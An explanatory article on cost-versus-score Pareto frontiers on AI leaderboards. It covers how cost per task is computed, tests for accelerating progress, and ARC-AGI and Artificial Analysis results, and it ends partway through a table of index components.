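# Cost-versus-score Pareto frontiers on AI leaderboards

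## What a cost-versus-score frontier shows, and how to test it for acceleration

A cost-versus-score Pareto frontier is the line on an AI leaderboard that joins the systems no rival beats on both price and performance. Leaderboards rank AI models by their results on a test, or benchmark, and many show only the score. This omits the cost, which matters now that the same model can earn extra points from a longer, more expensive run. OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Such models write out long stretches of working before they answer, and the user pays for that text. Some leaderboards therefore plot each system's running cost on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. The cost axis usually has a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The frontier is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied arrangements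 in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

The frontier shifts whenever a company releases a model that is cheaper or better than earlier ones. People use these shifts to judge how fast AI is progressing, and in particular whether progress has sped up at every price or only among the systems that cost the most to run. Readers can answer that question from the plot, but only if they distinguish between lower costs, higher scores and faster progress.

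### Dominance

Suppose four models take the same test.

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.05 | 40% |
| B | $0.50 | 55% |
| C | $0.80 | 52% |
| D | $5.00 | 70% |

Model B dominates model C because it costs less and scores higher, so on this evidence nobody has a reason to buy C. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and score and strictly better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates, here A, B and D. Model A has the lowest score of the four but is on the frontier because it is the cheapest.

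Whether a system on the frontier is a good buy depends on how much the user values a higher score. Model D, for example, costs ten times as much as B and scores 15 points higher. Dominance is also less certain than it looks on the plot. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so B's three-point lead over C could easily be luck.

A strict frontier is a staircase, although leaderboards often draw it as a sloping line. A buyer with $3 to spend per task gets model B and its score of 55%, because no system exists between B and D. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering, and a leaderboard may plot each setting as a separate point. A stretch of frontier that looks like several competing models can therefore be one model at five settings.

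### What goes into the cost of a task

Providers charge for text by the token, a chunk of a few characters, and they quote a token price per million. There are usually several prices. Fresh input is text the model has not seen before. Cached input is text the provider processed a moment ago and kept, and it is much cheaper. Output is dearest, and it includes the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, even where the user never sees the reasoning. Cost per task adds all of these up over the whole test and divides by the number of tasks:

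cost per task = (fresh input tokens × their price + cached input tokens × their price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose fresh input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output, including reasoning, $15. A task that uses 20,000 fresh tokens, 300,000 cached tokens, 10,000 reasoning tokens and 2,000 answer tokens then costs 6 + 9 + 15 + 3 = 33 cents, of which 3 cents pay for the answer.

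The large cached figure is typical of agents, which are models that repeatedly act and read the result. The software around the model (its harness) resends the whole transcript at every turn, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts the ratio of input to output tokens in working agents near 100 to 1, and the price of cached input at about a tenth of the list price. If a fraction h of the input comes from the cache and the provider bills it at a fraction κ of the normal rate, the average input price is the list price times (1 − h + κh). With h close to 1 and κ at 0.1, the same input costs about a tenth of what it would without caching.

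Caching also changes how spending is split between input and output. At 100 input tokens per output token, with each output token costing five times as much, input makes up 95% of an uncached bill but only two thirds of a fully cached one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives real figures for coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. At low reasoning effort, cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the spending, while output was 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the spending. Comparing agents by total token count therefore mostly compares their use of cheap cached input.

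Cache use varies from run to run, so a leaderboard must choose which cost to report. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports an estimate of what a typical customer would pay for the tokens used, rather than what the test run actually cost. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it combines the token counts that providers report with live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate.

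### Token price, cost per task and the provider's own cost

A model with a lower token price can cost more per problem if it uses more tokens. Suppose model X charges $2 per million output tokens and generates 60,000 reasoning tokens on a problem, while model Y charges $10 per million and generates 5,000. The problem costs 12 cents with X and 5 cents with Y.

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading reasoning models on nine tasks in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. A revised version of the paper, with twelve tasks, some of them for agents, raises the share to 32%.

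Token prices and task costs can also diverge over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services from 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted token prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly by half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The 0.73 estimate depends on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Even with this uncertainty, token prices and task costs can clearly follow different trends, and a frontier plot should use task costs.

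Even cost per task measures only what the customer pays. Outsiders rarely see what the provider spends to run the model. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) examines this gap with an auction in which providers bid to serve a user's queries. The cheapest bidder that meets a quality threshold wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, so no provider gains by misstating its costs. The winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. Those margins come from the paper's own platform, and margins on ordinary list prices may be quite different. A company with patient investors can also sell below cost. So when a frontier moves left, some of the movement may reflect price cuts rather than changes in the technology.

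### Leftward, upward, and the cost of the record

Suppose that a year later the frontier in the example has three new models on it, which score 55% at $0.05, 70% at $0.50 and 85% at $5.

The same shift in the frontier can be read horizontally, as a lower cost for a given score, or vertically, as a higher score for a given budget. The fixed-score cost is the lowest cost at which a given score is available on a given date. Over the past year it fell tenfold, from 50 cents to 5 cents a task for a score of 55%, and from $5 to 50 cents for 70%. The capped-cost score is the best score available without spending more than a given sum. At 5 cents a task, it rose 15 points over the same year, from 40% to 55%.

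The record cost, meaning the cost of running whichever system holds the top score, can rise while the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. If a company now releases a model that scores 90% at $40 a task, the record cost has gone up eightfold in the same year that every older score became ten times cheaper. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) opens up harder tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and harder tasks often need more steps anyway. The customer pays for those steps on every run. Meanwhile, the cost of any existing capability falls fast. People who disagree about whether AI is getting more expensive may therefore both be right if one means record scores and the other means fixed scores.

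### A straight-line model of the frontier

A simple equation ties the sideways and upward readings together:

score = a + b·log10(cost) + v·t

Here t is time in years, and a is the score that $1 buys at the start. The slope b is how many points a tenfold increase in spending adds on a given day. The speed v is how many points the whole frontier rises each year at a fixed cost. For a fixed score, log10(cost) must drop by v/b each year, so the cost falls by a factor of 10^(v/b) a year.

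With b = 15 and v = 15, the exponent is 1, so the cost of reaching a fixed score falls tenfold a year, which matches the example above.

If v stays at 15 but the test has a flatter frontier, where a tenfold increase in spending buys only 7.5 points, the exponent becomes 2 and the cost of a fixed score falls a hundredfold a year. A score that cost 50 cents costs half a cent a year later. The score at any given budget still rises by 15 points a year, as before. The cost falls faster only because each extra point costs more on a flatter frontier.

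A claim like "a hundred times cheaper in a year" reflects both how fast models improve and how little extra spending raises scores. If the cost of a fixed score falls tenfold a year on one test and a hundredfold on another, that difference alone doesn't show that models are improving faster on the second. Similarly, if that cost starts to fall faster on a single test, the frontier may simply have flattened. Checking whether scores under a fixed cost cap also began to rise faster would help tell whether improvement has sped up.

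### What acceleration would look like

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress. If the cost of a given score falls tenfold every year, from $5 to 50 cents to 5 cents, progress is very fast but not accelerating. If the cost fell tenfold one year and thirtyfold the next, progress would be accelerating. A test for acceleration therefore needs data from at least three dates, since two dates give only one rate.

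The table below extends the example to an index with no maximum score. In the first year, the frontier rises by 15 points at every price. The last three columns show three alternatives for the second year.

| Budget per task | Start | Year 1 | Year 2, steady | Year 2, faster at every price | Year 2, faster only at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| $0.50 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 85 |
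| $5.00 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 | 115 |

If progress accelerates at every price, each row gains 15 points and then 30. If it accelerates only at the top, the $5 row gains 15 and then 30, while the cheaper rows gain 15 both times. Record scores are 70, 85 and 115 in both cases. The cases differ only in the cheaper rows, so you can't distinguish them on a leaderboard that omits costs.

The expensive end of the frontier can improve faster than the cheaper end without accelerating. If the $5 row gains 20 points every year and the 5-cent row gains 10, the frontier gets steeper and the gap between rich and poor users widens, but each row is still improving at a constant rate.

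Any claim of acceleration also depends on the choice of scale. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every six months, the trend curves upward when plotted in hours but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers usually use the logarithmic scale and treat steady doubling as steady progress, which is a sensible convention.

Real frontiers also depart from the straight-line model in a way that can produce a false finding of acceleration. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score gets about 13 times cheaper a year. This need not contradict Zhu's flat price per task, because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest system that reaches each score, while Zhu's index draws on prices across the whole market. But the rate of decline falls from 75-fold a year when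 a system first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. Whatever the cause, an analyst who compares the rate of decline for this year's newest score level with the rate for one from 2024 will find "acceleration" even if this pattern has not changed, so a fair comparison uses score levels of the same age.

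### Epoch AI's test of the record scores

The most careful public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale
- the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time (Epoch used its logarithm)
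- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests
- an index that Epoch built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each series. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents constant progress since 2023. Another used two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other six bent upward, the most extreme being a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

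Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a flexible curve, because such a curve will nearly always fit better than a straight line. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how far its forecasts missed the later results, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average forecast error over the following six months. Epoch then dropped observations to see whether a different curve would rank first.

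Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The pair of straight lines predicted best across the three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, then a trend two to three times as steep as the older models' trend. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the evidence that the trend changed is stronger than the evidence for the shape of the change.

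WeirdML showed no acceleration; a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted that setting. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The exception still deserves some weight, because the three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train against those checks. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

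The newer figures fit two straight lines, with one change of pace around September 2024. Epoch AI reran the analysis on the Capabilities Index with data from 1 September 2026 and found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A November update of Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives 14 points a year.

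The straight-line trend may not last. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line predicts about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new score is at the very top of the range expected from steady progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rightly call it "just one data point".

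None of these series limits how much a model can cost to run. Epoch's standard version includes every model that scores higher than all earlier releases, and the alternative versions use the main numbered releases or the best score available each day. This matters because rising costs can speed up the growth of record scores. In the straight-line model, if the cost of running the record-setting model grows by a factor of 10^g each year, record scores rise by v + b·g points a year, where v comes from better models and b·g from moving along the frontier to more expensive ones. With v = 15 and b = 15, if that cost goes from constant to growing tenfold a year, record scores go from rising 15 points a year to rising 30, while the scores available on a fixed budget still rise 15 points a year.

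Epoch lists heavier spending on computation when models are used among the things that changed when the trend broke, so there is reason to suspect that spending contributed to the break. Higher spending could explain the one-off jump fairly easily, since a single move to models that generate ten times as much reasoning would produce one. The steeper trend afterwards is harder to explain this way, because spending on record-setting results would have to keep multiplying year after year. The alternative is that models began to improve faster at a given price. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cost data as well as release dates and scores.

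## ARC Prize: three generations of puzzles scored against cost

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes cost data, which Epoch's record-score series lacks. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit in 2024 to run ARC-AGI, a family of reasoning tests. Its leaderboard plots each system's score against the cost of the run. People find the tests easy, but AI systems at first scored close to zero on all three versions. Each version therefore gives a nearly complete history of a frontier, up to scores close to the maximum.

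### What the three tests measure

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. A task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks helps little. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its tasks combine several rules or steps. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

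ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can take a handful of actions, and gets no instructions, so it must work out even the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for a competition.

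The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on winning. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a median successful human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels carry more weight. A system that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would score 11%. A system with a very low score can therefore still have some ability, and a moderate gain in efficiency can raise its score a lot.

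### How ARC Prize verifies and plots a result

ARC Prize runs the official tests itself on "semi-private" tasks, which it never publishes but has to send to the companies that operate the models. Those companies agree not to keep them. By default the models get no web search or code tools. The cost of a run is the price of the tokens used at the provider's retail rate. Each result comes from a single run. The semi-private sets are small (100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1, 120 for ARC-AGI-2 and 55 games for ARC-AGI-3), so differences of a point or two mean little.

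Each line on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects one model's points at different levels of reasoning effort. The lines usually climb to the right and then flatten. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a June 2026 thread from ARC Prize, gives typical figures for ARC-AGI-1: 88.0% for $0.67 a task at low effort, 91.5% for $0.91 at medium, 92.0% for $1.04 at high and 92.5% for $2.33 at maximum. Going from high to maximum effort added half a point and more than doubled the cost. These lines are not the Pareto frontier, since other models may dominate some of their points.

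The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This limit dates from the launch of the public leaderboard, when ARC Prize offered to refund up to $2,500 of the cost of a verified record. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the gap between the refund and the limit gives entrants a reason to economise. Averaged over a whole test, the limit is $100 a task on ARC-AGI-1, $83 a task on ARC-AGI-2 and $182 a game on ARC-AGI-3. It cuts off the high-cost end of the frontier, so the chart cannot show record costs rising above it.

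The games of ARC-AGI-3 have made it hard to keep runs within the $10,000 limit. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it in June 2026, and ARC Prize said it would set a hard maximum per game. Three months later it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in twelve configurations, and all twelve exceeded the limit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs from $17,332 to $49,791 per configuration, about $359,000 in all. ARC Prize still published the figures and added GPT-6 to its list of results. In June it had decided against retesting six older models because that would have cost about $40,000. Neither the article nor the testing policy explains the exception for Astra, and in late November the policy still applied the limit to every semi-private run. Under a strict reading of the display rule, none of the twelve runs would appear on the chart.

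### ARC-AGI-1 and the "390-fold" claim

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test an unreleased version of its o3 reasoning model, usually called o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation currently estimates that the six-sample configuration cost $26 per task and the 1,024-sample configuration $4,560.

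The cheaper run was arguably the bigger advance. Two days earlier, a program by Jeremy Berman that used a language model to evolve candidate solutions had scored 53.6% for $2,900, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The six-sample run cost $2,680 at the current estimate, so the score achievable for under $3,000 rose by 22 points in two days.

A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 a task. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize calling this a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year" over o3-preview, which cost an estimated $4,500 a task. The $11.64 comes from real prices, but OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from another model's token price. It changed its choice of model more than once, and the ratio depends heavily on which estimate one uses.

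| Estimate for o3-preview with 1,024 samples | Cost per task | Ratio to GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the press, early 2025 | $3,400 | 292 |
| *ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025 | $20,000 | 1,718 |
| $200 for the six-sample run, times 172 | $34,400 | 2,955 |
| ARC Prize, using o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $4,560 | 392 |

Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives the $3,400 figure alongside an estimate of $200 for the six-sample run. These estimates are inconsistent, since the larger run used about 172 times as much computation. Either the $3,400 is based on an earlier estimate of about $20 for the smaller run, or it is missing a zero. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) pairs $200 with $20,000, which doesn't match a factor of 172 either.

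The latest estimate is the most convincing. It uses the price of o3-pro, a model from the same family, and matches the token count: 5.7 billion tokens over 100 tasks, at $80 per million, is $4,560 a task. ARC Prize adopted it on 10 December 2025, a day before Willison reported the claim. The change made the claim smaller, so there is no sign that ARC Prize picked the price to flatter the result.

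So 390 is a fair cost ratio for those two runs, but it is a weaker measure of progress than it seems. The cost fell because OpenAI no longer had to sample on a huge scale to score near 90%. GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million, about twice the price that ARC Prize assumed for o3-preview, so $11.64 paid for at most 69,000 output tokens a task. The 1,024-sample o3-preview run used 57 million tokens a task, or about 56,000 per sample. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore needed roughly as much text as o3-preview produced in one of its 1,024 attempts.

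Going from six samples to 1,024 raised o3-preview's score by only 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in spending. When a frontier is that flat, even a small gain in score translates into a large fall in the cost of a fixed score. Extending o3-preview's line down to $11.64 gives a score of about 74%, so a buyer with that budget gained roughly 17 points over the year. That gain describes the same change as "390 times cheaper", but it is much harder to misread.

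o3-preview is also an odd starting point because OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. In December 2024, customers could not buy a score of 88% at any price OpenAI had set. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with access to less computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% at medium effort.

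The fall in cost since then is based on more reliable prices. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 at medium effort scored 91.5% for $0.91. Six months earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored a point less at thirteen times the cost. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell thirteenfold a year on average, and much faster for newly reached scores. By autumn, several models, including Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash, had reached 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*, but that list omits costs, so it can't be used to extend the price series.

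ARC Prize also paid people roughly $5 per task to solve these tasks. The six-sample o3-preview run cost about five times as much, and GPT-5.2 Pro a little over twice as much. Opus 4.8 at low effort cost about a seventh as much. For scores above 90%, AI became cheaper than a paid person sometime between December 2025 and June 2026.

### ARC-AGI-2: a steeper frontier

ARC-AGI-2 began with almost every system near zero, and its frontier moved quickly once models began to solve it.

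| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
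| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85% | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

The mid-2025 row comes from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*. Most of the late-2025 rows come from the foundation's review of that year (ARC Prize, 2025), which also describes how Poetiq got its result. Poetiq's software makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose, check and revise a solution. This added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. GPT-5.2 Pro then reached the same score at half the cost, without the extra software.

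At the end of 2025, a tenfold increase in spending added about 16 points between NVARC and GPT-5.2 Pro, three times the slope of the o3-preview line on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.5 then beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 31 points at less than an eighth of the cost. For anyone with a fixed budget, this was a larger improvement than the 17 points on ARC-AGI-1, and it took less than half the time, although the fall in price was far smaller than the 390-fold one. Opus 4.8 was newer than GPT-5.5 but fell behind the frontier because it scored lower and cost more.

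ARC-AGI-2 also has results at about $2 a task from three dates roughly half a year apart, which most cost data lacks. The best listed scores were 8.6%, then 37.6%, then 85%, gains of 29 and 47 points. A point is easier to gain in the middle of the scale than near either end, so comparing these gains directly can mislead. One correction is to use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, which stretches the scale at both ends. Measured this way, the gains were 1.9 and 2.2, so progress at a fixed price was still a little faster in the second half-year, but a difference that small between three models is weak evidence of acceleration.

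NVARC needs separate treatment because it is specialised for these puzzles. It won the 2025 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, with a small model that the NVIDIA team trained on artificial puzzles and then trained further on each task during the test. The rules forbid internet access, so its 20 cents cannot include payment for a commercial model. Its score also comes from a different hidden set of tasks. In April 2025 the cheapest comparable general model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had scored 2.3% for 23 cents. Specialisation gave NVARC a score ten times as high at about that price, but only on this kind of puzzle.

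According to ARC Prize, the competition's Grand Prize required a score of 85% at about $2.50 per task. GPT-5.5 met both requirements but could not enter, because commercial models run over the internet, which the competition does not allow. Human test-takers, who as a group solved every task, cost $17 per task according to Data Phoenix, about nine times as much as GPT-5.5.

In the second half of 2026, cheaper models narrowed the gap to the top score. Google's Flash models rose from 60.4% in July to 84.6% in August and 89.2% in early September. The Chinese company DeepSeek's Flash models rose from 61.4% at the end of July to 78.1% in October. The top score had little room to improve and rose only from 92.5% (GPT-5.6) to 95.8% (GPT-6.2) over roughly the same period.

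Part of the fall in cost on both puzzle tests may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a task, matched numbers to the correct colours without being told what the numbers stood for. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, though it could not tell whether Google had intended this. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model then needs much less search on a real task. Such training moves spending from the test to the model's development, which the leaderboard doesn't count. Customers still get cheaper answers, but perhaps only on this sort of puzzle.

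### ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.5%. The runs cost thousands of dollars each. GPT-5.5, which did very well on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes many of the failures to the models identifying what an action did but not using this to work out how the game worked as a whole. Some mistook the game for Tetris or Breakout and wasted their moves on the wrong rules.

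Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5% in June, for about $10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one effort setting, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no cost for that test. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

This sequence mixes two kinds of test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), OpenAI blamed Sol's poor result partly on ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material.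 On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A common harness shows which model performs best under the same conditions, but customers will normally use the provider's own features. Since September, ARC Prize has tested models both ways. Its "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the provider's memory features.

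The widely repeated comparison of 7.8% for Sol with 99.9% for Astra therefore uses scores from two different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness as Sol, which is still a rise of about 55 percentage points in under two months.

Higher spending explains very little of the jump in scores. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000, and Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness for $26,098. If the extra money alone had produced those 61 points, a tenfold increase in spending would have to add almost 150 points on a 100-point scale. This helps answer the question that Epoch's record series left open, at least for ARC-AGI-3, where the 2026 leap in record scores came mostly from better models and better handling of their memory. The squared scoring exaggerates the leap because it pushes inefficient players'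 scores close to zero. ARC Prize also found that models tend to play at about human efficiency once they understand a game, which makes sudden jumps more likely.

### Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings under each harness. The costs per game below are total costs divided by 55, the number of semi-private games.

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: total cost | Per game |
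|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 | 98.4% | $18,147 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 | 98.4% | $19,285 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 | 98.0% | $21,298 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 | 96.7% | $23,457 | $426 |

Only two of the twelve runs are on the Pareto frontier, and both used the adapter. One scored 98.6% for $17,332 and the other 99.9% for $18,817. The second cost 9% more and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference of less than one game out of 55. Each was run only once, so the difference could be luck, and a sensible buyer would treat the two as the same point.

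In the standard column, maximum effort gave the highest score at the lowest cost, although more reasoning usually costs more. On a grid puzzle the model answers once, so extra reasoning only adds tokens. In a game, the total cost is roughly the number of actions times the cost of each action. More reasoning makes each action more expensive, but understanding the game greatly reduces the number of actions needed.

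Failure is especially expensive because ARC Prize stops a model only after it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. In a game with six equally long levels, a model that solves all six at Astra's pace uses as many actions as a human would on three levels. If it solves three levels at that pace and then gets stuck on the fourth until the limit, it uses as many as a human would on six and a half. The failed run uses more than twice as many actions as the successful one and earns less than a third of the points.

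The standard harness also makes each of those actions expensive, if it still discards reasoning as OpenAI described in July. This explanation is an inference, because ARC Prize doesn't break down the bills by number of actions, but it fits the figures. The total cost rises from $38,166 at low effort to $48,090 at medium, presumably because the model reasons more at each turn and still fails most of the time. It then falls by almost half at maximum effort, as the model solves more levels and stops wasting moves.

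With the adapter, costs also fall as effort rises, but much less steeply, because Astra solves nearly everything at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Across all runs, it was also about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

The bottom row is doubtful. TNW emphasizes that Astra without any reasoning scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best standard result. But Willison, who had access to the model on its release, says it has no "none" effort setting. The row may show Astra with a default amount of reasoning, which would also explain why "none" beat "low" by 18 points under the standard harness. The comparison holds without this row, since Astra scored 98.0% at low effort with the adapter.

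### People, specialised harnesses and cheaper models

The human test-takers earned $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra's best run cost $342 a game, 27 times the base pay for a human attempt. But human attempts often failed, while Astra's almost never did. If only two of the ten people who tried a game finished it, the foundation paid about $69 per success, and if six did, about $26. Astra therefore cost between five and thirteen times as much as a person per success. The frontier on ARC-AGI-1 crossed the human price in the first half of 2026, while the record-setting system on ARC-AGI-3 reached human-level play when it still cost far more than a person.

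Cheaper results exist on the 25 public games. In July 2026, seven weeks before Astra's release, a coding agent by Sergey Rodionov scored 99.0% for $400, or $16 a game. The agent writes a program that simulates each game, then plans inside the simulation. The result is self-reported, and anyone can study the public games in advance. In early tests by the foundation, one specialised harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Rodionov's result therefore shows what a well-designed harness can do on familiar games, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

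Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0% on the semi-private games on the day Astra's results came out. ARC Prize lists no cost for the run, but token prices allow a rough estimate. Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens according to Artificial Analysis (2026), against $10 and $50 for Astra. At Flash's prices, the tokens used in each of Astra's twelve runs would have cost between about $1,300 and $3,700. Flash may well have used more tokens, since it failed more often. Even so, it probably beat Opus 5's July record of 30.2% for less than the $10,000 that Opus 4.8 needed to score 1.5% in June.

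Other cheap models were much further behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.3% in September and 5.8% in October, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. All of these scores beat June's record of 1.5%, so cheap models were improving too, about four months behind the leaders. Over the same four months, however, the top score rose to 99.9%. For most of 2026, then, progress on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be speeding up mainly among the top models, while small models were closing the gap on ARC-AGI-2.

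## Artificial Analysis: a composite index plotted against cost per task

In late 2026, cheap models were catching up with the leaders on ARC Prize's puzzles but falling behind on its games. A broader set of tests gives a better idea of which pattern is typical. Artificial Analysis runs nine tests on each model, combines the results into a score out of 100 called the Intelligence Index, and plots that score against cost per task.

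### What the index contains

Version 5 of the index, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists these components:

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% |
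| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 70 | 15% |
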